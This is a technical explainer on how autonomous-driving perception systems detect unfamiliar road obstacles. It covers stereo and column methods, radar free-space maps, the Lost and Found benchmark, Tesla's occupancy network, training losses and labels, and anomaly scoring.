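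Small objects are harder to detect. An object 5 centimeters high and 20 meters away covers about six rows of pixels in images from these cameras. If the cameras are 1.2 meters above the road, the disparity of bare road changes by about one pixel over those six rows, while the disparity of the object stays constant. The algorithm has to detect this one-pixel difference, which a slightly wrong model of the road can hide.

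### The lowest obstacle point in each column

Levi, Garnett and Fetaya, two of whom worked at General Motors, replaced the second camera with a neural network. The network receives a strip of the image 24 pixels wide and predicts the row where the nearest obstacle meets the ground. Everything in the strip below that row is free space. The network outputs a probability for each of 50 possible positions, and a second step smooths the results across neighboring columns.

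The training labels came from a lidar on the roof of the car, so nobody had to draw boxes or choose class names. Software followed the lidar's depth readings up each image column until they stopped increasing as they would along a road, and labeled that row as the bottom of an obstacle. About 6,000 images yielded 331,000 labeled columns, although the lidar data were reliable enough in only about a quarter of the columns. The network's median error was under 3 pixels, but near the horizon 3 pixels can cover many meters of road. The network did slightly better than Levi and colleagues' own version of stereo stixels.

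Labels that come from lidar still depend on a human decision about what counts as an obstacle. *Real-time category-based and general obstacle detection for autonomous driving* (Garnett, Silberstein and colleagues, 2017) describes a later version in which the labeling software ignored anything less than 20 centimeters high. If a 15-centimeter-high beam lay in front of a parked car, the label would mark free space up to the car, and the network would be trained to treat the beam as clear road.

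The network also performed worse with a camera it had not been trained on. When Garnett and colleagues trained it on images from a roof camera and tested it on images from a low-mounted fisheye camera, it scored 0.740 on a scale from 0 to 1, compared with 0.833 for a network trained on the fisheye images. Training on both sets raised the score to 0.827.

### Why carmakers ran both kinds of detector

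The 2017 system from General Motors combined this column method with a class-based detector for vehicles, pedestrians and cycles. The class-based detector separates road users from one another and estimates which way a car is facing, so the planner can predict where each road user will go. The column method's obstacle points don't distinguish a wall from a pedestrian about to step into the road, but the method can detect shopping carts, construction barriers and animals that are missing from the class list.

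Running both tasks also added little processing time. They shared most of the early layers of one network, which took 33 milliseconds per image, compared with 27 for the class-based detector alone. Accuracy stayed about the same on six of eight measures and fell by 4.4% on the other two.

Daimler's researchers divided the work similarly. In *Detecting Unexpected Obstacles for Self-Driving Cars* (2016), Ramos, Gehrig and colleagues trained a network to find small objects on the road and left cars and pedestrians to other software.

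### Classifying every pixel

The Daimler network assigns each pixel to free space, unexpected obstacle or background. Unlike the column method, a pixel-by-pixel method can mark clear road beyond an obstacle. The network was trained on images in which people had outlined the road and the objects on it. The background class included ordinary cars and pedestrians as well as buildings and sky, so a system that used only the "unexpected obstacle" score could have missed a person.

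Ramos and colleagues therefore added the two other probabilities together:

evidence of an obstacle = p(unexpected obstacle) + p = 1 − p(free space)

They then combined this figure with evidence from stereo cameras. To favor reporting obstacles, they set the prior probability of an obstacle at 50%, although the actual probability in their data was below 1%.

*Combining Foundation Model Confidence and Monocular Depth for Training-Free Out-of-Distribution Segmentation* (Varghese, Hueger and Maag, 2026) describes a current version of this approach that needs no training on driving images. It uses SAM 2, a general-purpose model that outlines whatever a user points to. The method marks three points low in the image, where the road should be, as road and two points higher up as not road. SAM 2 then gives a confidence for each pixel, and one minus that confidence is the pixel's anomaly score, which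 measures how unfamiliar it looks. This setup relies on the road ahead being clear at the three chosen points. If an obstacle is close enough to cover one of them, the model may label the obstacle as road.

### Free space from radar

Radar can find free space in the dark, when cameras struggle. *NVRadarNet* (Popov, Gebhardt and colleagues, 2022) describes a network built at the chipmaker NVIDIA to do this. The network collects half a second of echoes from eight radars around the car and places them on a map seen from above. The map extends 100 meters in each direction and is divided into cells 25 centimeters wide. For each cell, the network predicts the probability that it is occupied.

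The labels again came mainly from lidar. Software removed the points on the road surface, then traced rays outward from the car to work out which cells were free, occupied or hidden from the lidar. The network learns to give the hidden cells a probability of 0.5, according to NVIDIA's *Detecting Obstacles and Drivable Free Space with RadarNet*.

To find the edge of the free space, the software searches outward in each direction until the probability that a cell is occupied reaches a threshold. If the threshold is above 0.5, the search passes through cells that the sensors never observed, and the software treats hidden road as clear.

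The predicted edge was wrong by an average of 3.1 meters on NVIDIA's own data and 10.6 meters on the public nuScenes dataset, which has older and sparser radars. The network also detects vehicles, but its F-score for this, which combines missed and false detections on a scale from 0 to 1, fell from 0.73 within 10 meters to 0.23 between 70 and 100 meters. The network takes only 1.5 milliseconds to run, and Popov and colleagues report that it can distinguish stationary cars from background noise, which older radar software did badly. But none of these figures measures how often it would detect a stopped truck in time at highway speed.

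### Lost and Found

Pinggera and colleagues created the Lost and Found dataset to test how well cameras detect lost cargo. They placed 37 types of objects, including pallets, tires, balls and toy cars, on streets and filmed them from a moving car. The dataset has 112 video sequences with 2,104 labeled images. *Perception Datasets for Anomaly Detection in Autonomous Driving*, a 2023 survey, reports that the recordings were made in the Stuttgart area, typically in housing areas, parking lots and industrial areas, so they do not test highway driving. Most objects are between 10 and 70 meters away, and the farthest in the test set is 110 meters away.

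Ramos and colleagues compared several methods on it in 2016. Their count was generous, since one correct strip anywhere on an object was enough.

| Method | Objects detected | False strips per image | Images with a false strip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stixels | 17.7% | 41.6 | 60.0% |
| Stereo test of small patches | 55.4% | 0.6 | 28.0% |
| Three-class pixel network | 73.8% | 0.1 | 5.3% |
| Network and stereo combined | 82.8% | 0.5 | 24.4% |

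Stixels did badly because the test streets had bumps and dips that the road model got wrong. The second method, which Pinggera and colleagues had designed, needs no such model. It checks whether a flat or an upright surface better fits the two images at each small patch, and it could detect objects 5 centimeters high at 20 meters. The combined system found more than 90% of objects up to 50 meters away. Its network had trained on part of the dataset, and only nine of the 35 object types in the test set were new to it, so the score mostly reflects types it had trained on. In ordinary driving, the combined system gave one false alarm every 2 kilometers, or about one a minute at 110 km/h.

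Researchers still use the dataset, but they now usually rank methods by how well they classify pixels. They also publish object-level scores, which require a closer overlap than the 2016 count did, so neither is comparable with the old detection rates. The usual pixel measure is average precision, the share of flagged pixels that belong to an obstacle, averaged over thresholds from strict to loose. In a version of the dataset without objects from familiar classes, a method called PixOOD scored 85.1%, the highest in the review *Out-of-Distribution Segmentation in Autonomous Driving* (Shoeb, Nowzad and Gottschalk, 2025). A simple method based on a network's class probabilities scored 30.1%. Varghese and colleagues reached 71.5% without any training on roads. On another subset, *LARAD* (2026) reports 93.6% for PixOOD and 77.8% for its own, newer method.

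*Towards Real-Time PixOOD* (de Martino, Aromolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that PixOOD still ranked first in July 2026. PixOOD compares each image patch with 19 familiar classes and gives a high anomaly score to a patch that fits none of them. It therefore looks for unfamiliar things rather than clear road, so an ordinary car in the lane should get a low score.

These scores leave out most of the image, because the standard test counts only pixels in the road region, which people marked by hand. When de Martino and colleagues scored the whole image, the average precision of their smaller version of PixOOD fell from 87.5% to 0.2% because it raised so many false alarms on buildings, trees and sky. A car would have to find the road region itself before it could use such a method.

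A method can also have a high pixel score and still miss objects. LR, the method with the best object-level score in the review by Shoeb and colleagues, could catch 95% of obstacle pixels only by flagging the entire road as well. It evidently mistook some obstacle pixels for perfectly ordinary road.

### Hard cases

Methods that measure height and methods that rely on appearance give different results for a flat sheet of cardboard. Stixels treat it as road, which is correct because a car can drive over it, and Lost and Found likewise counts objects under 5 centimeters as harmless. But a method that ignores low objects can also miss a solid one. None of the stereo methods that Pinggera and colleagues tested detected a low piece of square timber. A network that relies on appearance is more likely to mark both the timber and the cardboard as blocked, so the car may brake or swerve for cardboard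 it could have driven over.

Shadows, tar patches and manhole covers also look different from the surrounding asphalt, so they can cause false alarms. Varghese and colleagues reduced these by using a second network to estimate depth. They compared the median depth of each suspicious region with that of the road around it, and discarded the region if the two were almost equal. This raised their object-level score from 23.0% to 33.7% on one set of street videos, but only from 48.9% to 49.6% on Lost and Found. Geometric methods can also produce false alarms from shadows. In one scene from Ramos and colleagues, a shadow across the road and a slight misalignment of the cameras caused a false alarm in the stereo method, while the pixel network correctly marked the road as clear.

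A grey object on grey asphalt is more dangerous because, if the system makes an error, it is likely to report clear road. Varghese and colleagues found that SAM 2 sometimes gave high road confidence to other surfaces with a similar texture, until they restricted it to the lower 70% of the image. That restriction doesn't help when the grey object is in the lane. Stereo is only a partial backup because it needs visible texture to match the two images. The patch test of Pinggera and colleagues gives no result where texture is lacking, and a planner that treats a missing result as "no obstacle" is again assuming the road is clear until an object is detected. Lidar and radar are the better check here because they don't depend on color.

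A load hanging above the road, such as a pipe sticking out of the back of a truck, creates a different problem. A single-camera column method finds the lowest visible edge of an obstacle and assumes that it touches the ground. For a camera at height H and an edge at height h and distance Z, the apparent distance is:

Z · H / (H − h)

To a camera 1.2 meters above the road, a pipe 0.9 meters above the road and 20 meters away seems to touch the ground 80 meters away. If the pipe is higher than the camera, its edge appears above the horizon and does not shorten the free space. Stereo and lidar measure the distance to the pipe directly, but a top-down map still has to record whether the car fits underneath. NVIDIA adds a category for things a car can drive under, such as bridges and overhanging trees. Occupancy networks represent height more directly by predicting which small cubes of space are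 filled.

The pale roof of an overturned truck should be one of the easier cases. It is large and upright, and it usually contrasts with the asphalt at its base, where a column method detects the edge. But the small items in Lost and Found don't resemble it, so good results on that dataset are only indirect evidence. PixOOD might even give the roof a low anomaly score, because its familiar classes include walls and buildings. The method of Varghese and colleagues searches for obstacles inside the outline of the road. A truck that covers the road up to its edge and rises above the horizon would probably fall outside that outline, so the method would mark the road as ending at the truck without listing an obstacle. The car would then brake for the truck only if its planner stops at the end of the free space, not just for listed obstacles.

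## Occupancy networks: predicting which parts of space are filled

An occupancy network divides the space around the car into small cubes called voxels and predicts whether each one is filled or empty. Unlike a free-space network, which describes only the road surface, it also covers the space above the road, so it can represent a pipe that overhangs the lane or a truck that hides the road completely and rises above the horizon.

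Robots have long used occupancy grids, maps in which each cell holds the probability that something is there. They usually fill in these maps from lidar or sonar, which measure distance directly. Predicting a three-dimensional grid from camera images is newer. *QueryOcc* (2025) traces this research back to MonoScene, a 2022 network that worked from a single image. The commercial motive is cost. *A Survey on Occupancy Perception for Autonomous Driving* (2024) points out that cameras are cheap, while putting lidar on every car is expensive.

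### Why Tesla changed its approach

Much of what is publicly known about Tesla's occupancy network comes from a workshop talk, Ashok Elluswamy's *[CVPR'22 WAD] Keynote* (2022), and from the company's AI Day presentation a few months later. Elluswamy was then Tesla's director of Autopilot software.

Tesla's more advanced driving software at first handled general obstacles by classifying every pixel as drivable or not drivable. Elluswamy mainly objected that the planner needs positions in space, and this method gives them only in the image. An error of a few pixels near the horizon can move the edge of the drivable area by many meters. The method also gives no heights, which makes overhanging obstacles hard to handle. He considered predicting a distance for every pixel instead, but the resulting points became inconsistent farther from the car, and straight walls came out wavy.

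Tesla originally wanted the occupancy network to cover only static objects such as walls and trees. A separate moving-object network detected vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists. Elluswamy showed a case from internal testing where this division failed because a pickup truck looked like a fence. The moving-object network classified it as a truck while it was moving on the highway, but stopped treating it as a moving object after it had stood at a traffic light for several minutes. Pedestrians were also hard to classify, because a crouching pedestrian can look like a pile of trash from far away and a mannequin can look like a pedestrian. Elluswamy called sorting out such cases "an impossible fight", and his team made the occupancy network cover everything, moving or not.

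The pickup is a first-hand example of a Tesla network losing track of a vehicle because of its class, although a truck waiting at a light is a much milder case than one lying across a highway. Elluswamy did not mention overturned trucks in the talk, but *Tesla FSD Occupancy Network Explained* (Stephen, 2022), a Chinese trade article, gives a white overturned truck as an example of what older detectors miss and an occupancy network should catch.

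### From eight cameras to a grid of voxels

The network receives video from eight cameras, each recording 1.2-megapixel images at 36 frames per second. According to Stephen, the version Tesla presented at AI Day uses raw sensor data instead of processed images, which preserves more detail in poor light.

The software first corrects each camera image for differences between cars, because manufacturing tolerances can slightly change a camera's direction and its position can differ between models. Standard image networks then turn each corrected image into features, which are lists of numbers that summarize what each part of the image contains.

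The next step moves this information from flat images into three-dimensional space. Tesla uses attention, a method by which a network learns how much weight to give each piece of its input. Each position in the grid has a query, a list of numbers q computed from its coordinates. Each location i in the camera images supplies a key kᵢ, which the network compares with the query, and a value vᵢ, which holds the information to pass on. Elluswamy gave no equations, but the standard form is:

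aᵢ = exp(q · kᵢ / √d) / Σⱼ exp(q · kⱼ / √d)

voxel feature = Σᵢ aᵢ vᵢ

Here aᵢ is the weight on image location i, and d is the length of the query and key lists. For a voxel 40 meters ahead and 1 meter above the road, a well-trained network should put most of the weight where that point would appear in the front cameras' images, and almost none on the rear camera's image.

Attention combines the eight views in one step, so later software doesn't have to merge eight separate predictions. But all the voxels along one line of sight appear at the same pixel, so the network still has to estimate distance to work out which is filled.

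Computing a long list of features for every small voxel would take too much time. The network therefore computes them on a coarse grid and uses further layers to produce a finer one.

Earlier frames supply more evidence, but the car has moved since it recorded them. At 110 km/h, it travels about 85 centimeters between consecutive frames. The software stores recent grids of features, shifts them to account for the car's measured motion and combines them with the current grid. A stationary truck then appears in the same place across the grids, which helps distinguish it from a brief false reading. The stored grids also help when an object disappears from view. *Enhanced User Interface Generation for Parking Based on Occupancy Machine Learning Models* (2025), a patent application that builds on an earlier Tesla filing, gives the example of a concrete parking block that leaves the rear camera's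 view as the car backs up. The network uses the car's movement to keep estimating the block's position.

The combined features produce three kinds of output:

- **Occupancy** is the probability that something fills the voxel.
- **Occupancy flow** is the direction and speed at which the contents of the voxel are moving. Without it, the planner would treat a car driving ahead in the same lane as a wall and brake.
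- **Class** is an optional label that can help the planner choose a response. The occupancy output does not depend on it.

Stephen reports that the AI Day version can also return a prediction for any point the planner queries, at a finer resolution than the grid. *Implicit Occupancy Flow Fields for Perception and Prediction in Self Driving* (2023) explains that predicting the whole volume wastes most of the computation, because a planner needs to check only the points along its candidate paths. It also notes that predicting occupancy directly avoids the confidence threshold that can make a class-based detector discard an overturned truck. A planner that receives probabilities can slow the car for something that is 30% likely to be there.

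Tesla's patent filings broadly match the talks. PatSnap's *Patent Drafting Analysis of Tesla's AI Vision-Based Occupancy Determination*, an AI-generated summary of the main application, lists the same sequence of steps as the talks (image features, spatial attention, alignment over time and upsampling) and names Elluswamy as one of the four inventors. The application defines occupancy as whether an object with mass fills the voxel, which should exclude shadows and reflections. The Daily Upside's *Tesla Patent Could Fix Phantom Braking as It Continues Autonomous Ambitions* describes the application as an attempt to stop cars from braking for optical illusions.

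Elluswamy said the network ran in about 10 milliseconds on the car's computer, faster than the cameras supply images. He showed videos of it working, including one in which a trash bin flew out in front of the car, but gave no figures for how many obstacles it missed or how often it reported ones that were not there. In August 2022 he wrote on Twitter that Tesla already used the network's predictions to prevent collisions, and that Autopilot prevented about 40 crashes a day in which drivers had pressed the accelerator instead of the brake, according to Teslarati (2022). This is Tesla's own count. The examples of this pedal mistake in his talk were cars heading for a person, a river and a storefront, which provide little evidence about obstacles on a highway.

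### The probability and the loss for one voxel

The last layer of an occupancy network gives each voxel a raw score z. A formula called the sigmoid turns this into the probability p that the voxel is filled:

p = 1 / (1 + exp(−z))

The sigmoid converts a score into a single probability that the space is filled, and a score of 0 gives 50%. Uncertainty about whether the object is a truck or a bus does not lower this probability, though it can lower the class probabilities that a softmax produces in a class-based detector.

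Training compares p with a label y, which is 1 for a filled voxel and 0 for an empty one. The usual penalty is the binary cross-entropy:

L = −[y · log p + (1 − y) · log(1 − p)]

The training software averages this loss over all labeled voxels. Each step changes the raw score in proportion to y − p, so the correction is large when the network assigns a high probability to the wrong answer.

Suppose a training recording includes an overturned box truck with its roof facing the car. The table shows invented scores along a line from the car into the truck.

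| Voxel | Label y | Raw score z | Probability p | Loss L | Push on z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Air 1 meter in front of the roof | 0 | −2.0 | 12% | 0.13 | down 0.12 |
| Just inside the truck, at the roof panel | 1 | −1.0 | 27% | 1.31 | up 0.73 |
| Middle of the cargo box | none | 0.5 | 62% | not counted | none |

The network misses the roof panel, giving it only a 27% probability of being filled. The loss there is ten times as high as for the air in front, and training pushes the score up strongly. If the score rises to 2.0, the probability becomes 88% and the loss falls to 0.13. The voxel in the middle of the cargo box has no label because no sensor could see into the box. The missing label does little harm, since a car would hit the roof first.

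This calculation does not use object categories such as "truck". An occupancy network needs only a measurement showing that something was there, so a sofa or a mattress gets the same label as a car instead of counting as background. This is the strongest reason to expect occupancy networks to do better on unfamiliar objects.

The formula can also give a low loss to a network that detects nothing, because more than 90% of the voxels in a typical scene are empty. If 5% are filled, a network that gives every voxel a 5% probability of being filled has an average loss of only 0.20, compared with 0.69 for a network that gives every voxel 50%. Engineers can correct for this by giving filled voxels extra weight in the loss. Without enough extra weight, the network will tend to predict "empty" wherever the evidence is unclear, whereas a free-space system treats unclear road as blocked.

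### Where the labels come from

People cannot label millions of voxels by hand, so software has to produce most of the labels from sensor measurements.

One method combines many lidar sweeps, correcting for the car's motion, because a single sweep leaves gaps between its points. The software marks voxels that contain points as filled and voxels that a laser pulse passed through as empty. It leaves out voxels that no pulse reached. Some software also fits a continuous surface through the points, because small voxels would otherwise leave holes in walls and vehicles.

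Anything that moves during the recording, such as a passing car, would leave a long trail of filled voxels. Dataset builders usually prevent this by using human-drawn boxes to cut out each moving object, combining its points separately, and putting it back in the right place for each frame. The boxes cover only the classes on a list, so a tire rolling across the road may still leave a trail. An overturned truck that stays still should not leave one.

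Labels made from lidar can also be poor because of how the lidar data is converted into occupancy maps. *Accurate Training Data for Occupancy Map Prediction in Automated Driving* (Kälble, Wirges and colleagues, 2024) found that the conversion methods behind current benchmarks and training datasets produce very low-quality maps. A network trained on these maps will learn some of their errors, and a test that uses them as the correct answer will sometimes penalize a correct prediction.

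Tesla's other method reconstructs the scene from video after the drive. Its customers' cars upload clips, and software on Tesla's servers calculates where each camera was and builds a three-dimensional model. Unlike the network in the car, this software can use frames from later in the drive, when the car is closer to objects that were only a few pixels wide at first.

The reconstruction draws on neural radiance fields (NeRFs), models that learn the shape of a scene by trying to reproduce photographs of it. To predict one pixel, the software follows the line of sight through the voxels and adds up their colors c:

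color = Σᵢ wᵢ cᵢ, where wᵢ = pᵢ · (1 − p₁) · (1 − p₂) · … · (1 − pᵢ₋₁)

The weight wᵢ is the chance that the line of sight passes through all the earlier voxels and stops at voxel i. If three voxels in a row have occupancy probabilities of 10%, 80% and 90%, their weights are 0.10, 0.72 and 0.16, so the second voxel contributes most of the color. If the predicted pixel is gray and the photograph shows the white roof of a truck, the training software uses the error to adjust the colors or the probabilities along that line.

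Elluswamy described training the occupancy network with this kind of comparison as well as with direct occupancy labels. The photographs don't have to show anything on a list of classes, but they do have to be clear. He said that glare, dirt on the windshield and raindrops produced bad artifacts. To address this, his team compared more stable descriptions of the image as well as raw colors. Large, evenly colored surfaces, such as the plain roof of a box truck, are also difficult because many different shapes can reproduce the same photograph. The edges of the roof still help determine its position.

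A year later, in *[CVPR'23 WAD] Keynote* (2023), Elluswamy said that Tesla combined clips from several cars that had driven through the same place. He said Tesla used a hybrid of NeRF and other reconstruction methods because NeRFs can produce attractive images from fuzzy geometry. Combining trips works well for barriers and road surfaces. It should help less with a wreck, which few cars pass before a crew removes it. When an audience member asked about moving objects, Elluswamy replied that vehicles were easy because the software already classed them as movable. For arbitrary objects, such as flying trash bins, the software had to use other signals in the data. Tesla's video labels for moving objects therefore also work best when the objects are familiar.

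Tesla's patent filings describe further sources of labels. PatSnap summarizes one claim as training on paired data from cameras and other sensors, so that the finished network needs only cameras. The 2025 parking application describes sending cars with various sensors along chosen routes, and allows for a human reviewer to produce some of the labels. Patent applicants list many options in order to claim them, so the filings do not establish which ones Tesla uses. According to a report on AI Day by the chip-design software company Cadence, Tesla used 1.4 billion video frames and 100,000 hours of graphics-processor time for training, and 4,000 processors just for automatic labeling.

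### Learning occupancy without human labels

UnO, a 2024 network from the self-driving truck developer Waabi, learns from lidar recordings alone, without human labels. During training, it receives several past sweeps and predicts occupancy at later moments. The software checks these predictions against the laser pulses from those moments. If a pulse came back from 60 meters away, the space between the sensor and that point must have been empty, and the space just behind the point must have been filled. The software picks points from both stretches and scores the predictions there with the same binary cross-entropy as before.

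Each laser pulse is timestamped, so the software does not have to combine sweeps into one picture or use boxes to cut out moving objects. A rolling tire therefore produces correct labels just as a car does. The network still learns only from what the laser hit, and a thin, dark or low object may return few pulses or none.

Labels remain useful for separating one object from another. A later Waabi model, *DIO* (2025), can pick out the occupancy of an individual object when the user indicates a point on it, and it was trained on human-drawn boxes as well as lidar. A planner needs this separation to predict that two vehicles standing side by side will drive off in different directions, though it can avoid hitting them without it.

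*QueryOcc* trains a camera-based network without manual labels, using individual points in space and time taken from neighboring frames, much as UnO does with lidar. According to its abstract, one existing method, comparing rendered images with photographs, teaches the network about shape only indirectly, and the other, using grids built from accumulated lidar points, limits how precise the predictions can be.

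*Test Time 3D Occupancy Prediction* (2026) uses the outputs of large general-purpose vision models to build the grid while the car is driving. It represents the scene as soft three-dimensional blobs, tracks the moving ones, accumulates the static ones and converts them all into voxels of any chosen size. Smoothing out noise in the vision models' predictions still proved useful, so errors in those models can carry over into the grid.

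### Semantic occupancy and the catch-all class

Semantic occupancy also gives each filled voxel a class. A planner can use the class, for example, to leave more room for a pedestrian than for a hedge. But the classes come from a fixed list, which brings back some of the problems of class-based detectors.

Many semantic networks use a single softmax over all the classes plus "empty". Suppose such a network gives a voxel in the roof of an overturned truck these probabilities: empty 30%, truck 25%, building 25% and bus 20%. "Empty" is the most likely single answer, so software that picks the top answer reports clear space, although the network has put the chance that something is there at 70%. Engineers can avoid this by first calculating

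p(filled) = 1 − p(empty)

and choosing a class only afterward. Tesla's design, in which occupancy does not depend on the class, avoids it too.

The training labels also need a way to represent objects that don't belong to any listed class. Public benchmarks, the shared datasets researchers use to compare networks, do this in different ways.

| Benchmark | Source of the scenes | Classes scored | Treatment of unlisted objects |
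|---|---|---|---|
| SemanticKITTI | Drives around Karlsruhe, Germany | 19 | Leaves "other-object" voxels out of the score |
| OpenOccupancy | nuScenes | 16 | Leaves them out of the score |
| Occ3D | nuScenes and Waymo | 17 in the nuScenes version | Scores them as one catch-all class |

SemanticKITTI also has an "other-vehicle" class, but it covers vehicles such as buses and trams, not debris. In the nuScenes version of Occ3D, the catch-all class "others" includes animals, strollers, debris, ambulances and police cars, because the original dataset leaves all of these off its main list. A network trained on it learns the same label for an ambulance and a piece of fallen cargo. That is acceptable for braking, since the voxel counts as filled either way. But the network still learns "others" from examples, and a mattress may not resemble any of them.

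Researchers usually rank networks by mean intersection over union, the overlap between predicted and labeled voxels averaged over the classes. The catch-all class makes up one-seventeenth of the score in Occ3D's nuScenes version and none of it in the other two benchmarks, so a network could rank first while missing most unlisted objects. Scoring only whether each voxel is filled or empty helps only somewhat, because a mattress covers about 20 of Occ3D's voxels, while roads, buildings and trees cover tens of thousands.

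There is some evidence that occupancy helps a planner in ordinary traffic. *Scene as Occupancy* (2023) introduced OpenOcc, another benchmark based on nuScenes, which labels each filled voxel with its motion and one of 16 classes. In planning tests, the paper's occupancy method reduced the collision rate by 15% to 58%. Since the scenes come from normal driving, most of this gain probably comes from better descriptions of familiar road users, such as a truck with pipes sticking out of the back, rather than from detecting unfamiliar ones.

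### Adoption in China

Several Chinese companies announced similar networks within about a year of AI Day. In April 2023, Huawei presented version 2.0 of its driver-assistance system, ADS, with a network called General Obstacle Detection, or GOD. Huawei said the network could detect irregular obstacles outside the "white list" of known classes. Unlike Tesla, Huawei combined cameras with lidar and radar, so its network did not have to infer every distance from images.

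Li Auto said in June 2023 that its AD Max 3.0 software included an occupancy network, which it had improved with NeRF methods. In October 2023, XPeng announced that its XNet 2.0 would combine occupancy with its existing top-down map of roads and vehicles. The companies' own descriptions are good evidence that the approach spread quickly, but weaker evidence of how many unfamiliar obstacles the cars detect.

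### The case for occupancy networks in four premises

The argument that an occupancy network would prevent a crash like the one in Taiwan rests on four premises:

1. A solid obstacle fills space.
2. The network marks filled space, whatever fills it.
3. It does so early enough and in fine enough detail.
4. The car acts on the result.

If all four conditions hold, the car should avoid an overturned truck even when no one has ever labeled one, but it may still hit the truck if any condition fails.

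Solid obstacles fill space almost by definition, but filled space is an imperfect sign of danger. Elluswamy pointed out in his 2023 talk that smoke occupies space and blocks light, but a car can drive through it, and that occupancy alone does not distinguish flying paper from something hard. An open manhole, by contrast, is dangerous because it is empty.

It is much less certain that the network marks filled space regardless of what fills it. Its training labels do not need to name objects, which removes the main reason that class-based detectors learn to ignore unlisted ones. But a camera network still infers depth from patterns in its training data, where nearly all the filled voxels belong to roads, buildings, plants and ordinary vehicles. Experiments are needed to determine whether it has learned what solid things look like in general or only what these things look like.

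Elluswamy put the maximum braking of a Tesla at 10 or 11 meters per second squared. At 10, a car traveling at 110 km/h needs about 47 meters to stop after the brakes take hold, and gentler braking requires a much longer distance. The grid has to reach well beyond that distance so the car has time to react, and its voxels must be small enough to show the obstacle.

Finally, the planner has to brake or steer when the network reports an obstacle. Elluswamy said in 2023 that Tesla made sure its planning system took the occupancy output into account when avoiding collisions. But smoke, paper and false readings also produce filled voxels, so engineers have a reason to make the planner discount some of them. A planner that discounts too many could ignore a real truck.

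## Whether occupancy networks register objects absent from their training

A camera-based occupancy network may have learned how cars, walls and trees look, rather than how solid things look in general. If so, it may mark the space where a mattress lies as empty.

Few published tests directly measure whether occupancy networks register objects absent from their training. Most measure whether a network can identify an object as unfamiliar, which is a different ability. A network may mark a mattress as solid without flagging it as unfamiliar, and the car could still brake for it.

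### How a network infers depth from an image

The clearest demonstration of the problem comes from van Dijk and de Croon (2019), in *How do neural networks see depth in single images?*. They studied MonoDepth, a network that estimates the distance of every pixel in a single photograph. They pasted cars into street photographs and varied either the size of the car or its height in the image. Moving a car up or down changed the estimated distance, but changing only its size had no effect. The network was relying on the point where the object touches the ground:

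Z = f · H / y

Here Z is the distance, f the focal length in pixels, H the camera's height, and y the number of pixel rows between the horizon and the point of contact. With a focal length of 700 pixels and a camera 1.5 meters above the road, an object that touches the ground 35 rows below the horizon is 30 meters away.

This formula holds for any object that stands on the road, familiar or not. But when the researchers pasted in a refrigerator and a dog, neither of which appeared in the training images, the depth estimate showed flat road in their place. Plain black triangles did register as obstacles, so unfamiliarity alone was not the cause. The bottom edge mattered most. Nearly every car in the training images has a dark shadow underneath it, and when the researchers added similar shadows under the refrigerator and the dog, both appeared in the depth estimate, though the refrigerator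 appeared only up to the gap between its two doors.

MonoDepth had therefore learned a general way to calculate distance, but it needed a strong contact edge, like a car's, to apply it. Its average error also rose from 12% to 24% of the true distance when each object had a single flat color instead of texture, which suggests that the plain roof of a box truck could cause similar errors. However, the study covers one old network that used one image at a time. Current occupancy networks combine several cameras and earlier frames, so the study shows a way they could fail but not how often they do.

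Newer networks still lose accuracy on data unlike their training data. *OccAny* (2026) describes an occupancy network trained once and then run on datasets and camera arrangements absent from its training. The network predicted occupancy better than general-purpose 3D vision models, but much worse than networks trained with full labels on the same kind of data as the test.

### The painted-wall tests

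In March 2025 Mark Rober, an engineer who makes science videos, filmed a Tesla Model Y on Autopilot driving at about 40 mph into a polystyrene wall printed with a picture of the road behind it. A Lexus fitted with lidar stopped for the same wall. Critics objected that Rober had not tested Full Self-Driving (FSD), Tesla's more advanced driver-assistance software.

Kyle Paul, another video maker, then tried FSD in two cars. A Model Y with Tesla's older Hardware 3 computer, running version 12 of the software, did not slow for his wall, and Paul had to brake. A Cybertruck with the newer Hardware 4 computer, running version 13, stopped by itself. The two vehicles differed in software, computer and cameras, so the comparison cannot show which of these caused the different results. Neither video shows what the cars' occupancy networks predicted.

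A wall painted to look like the road ahead is hard for cameras to detect because the picture contains the usual cues for a road that continues into the distance. As the car approaches, though, the painted scene grows faster than distant scenery would. If the wall is 40 meters away and the car drives 10 meters closer, everything painted on it appears a third larger, while real scenery 400 meters away would appear less than 3% larger. A network that compares frames could use this difference, but it has to give motion more weight than appearance.

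In *3D Visual Illusion Depth Estimation*, Yao, Liu and colleagues (2025) collected almost 3,000 scenes in which something flat looks three-dimensional. These illusions also fooled leading depth methods of every kind they tested, including ones that use two cameras or several views. None of this predicts how a car would handle a wreck, because a truck's roof carries no picture of a receding road. But the wall shows that a camera system can miss even a large, solid obstacle directly ahead if its appearance is misleading enough.

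### Filled, misnamed or reported as empty

An occupancy network can respond to an unfamiliar object in three ways:

- It marks the space as filled and gives it no name, or a catch-all one.
- It marks the space as filled but gives it the wrong name.
- It reports the space as empty.

Only the last of these hides the obstacle. In *Out-of-Distribution Semantic Occupancy Prediction*, Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025) ran their network on a real street with a box lying in the road, and it labeled the box a motorcycle. A car should brake for either, although a planner might predict that a motorcycle will ride away.

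The one dangerous wrong label for an obstacle is "road". Asphalt is solid, so a semantic occupancy network also marks road voxels as filled, and the planner has to treat them as drivable. If the network labels a low obstacle as road, the planner will ignore it as if the space were empty.

Networks sometimes register only part of an object. *ProOOD* (Zhang, Duan and colleagues, 2026), a follow-up by much of the same team, reports that an existing network called SGN mistook a piece of clothing for a bicyclist and marked only a few scattered voxels of the clothing as filled. If later software discarded isolated voxels as noise, nothing would remain of the object.

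### Scoring how unfamiliar a voxel looks

Researchers try to catch these errors by giving each voxel an anomaly score. One common score is entropy, which is high when the network spreads its probability over many classes:

entropy = −Σₖ pₖ log pₖ

Here pₖ is the probability of class k. With four classes, if the network gives each 25%, the entropy is 1.39, the highest possible value. If it gives "motorcycle" 97% and each of the others 1%, the entropy is 0.17.

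Entropy therefore misses confident mistakes, which are common. In the 2025 tests, CGFormer, an occupancy network that is accurate on ordinary scenes, often confidently labeled animals and garbage bags as bicycles or motorcycles.

A second kind of score measures how far a voxel is from a typical member of its predicted class. The typical member, called a prototype, is an average of the numbers that the network computes for voxels of that class. The score compares the direction of the voxel's own list of numbers, u, with that of the prototype, v:

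score = 1 − (u · v) / (|u| |v|)

If the prototype for "motorcycle" is (3, 4), a voxel with the numbers (4, 3) scores 0.04 and looks typical. A voxel with the numbers (4, −3) scores 1 and looks very unusual, even if the network gave "motorcycle" a very high probability.

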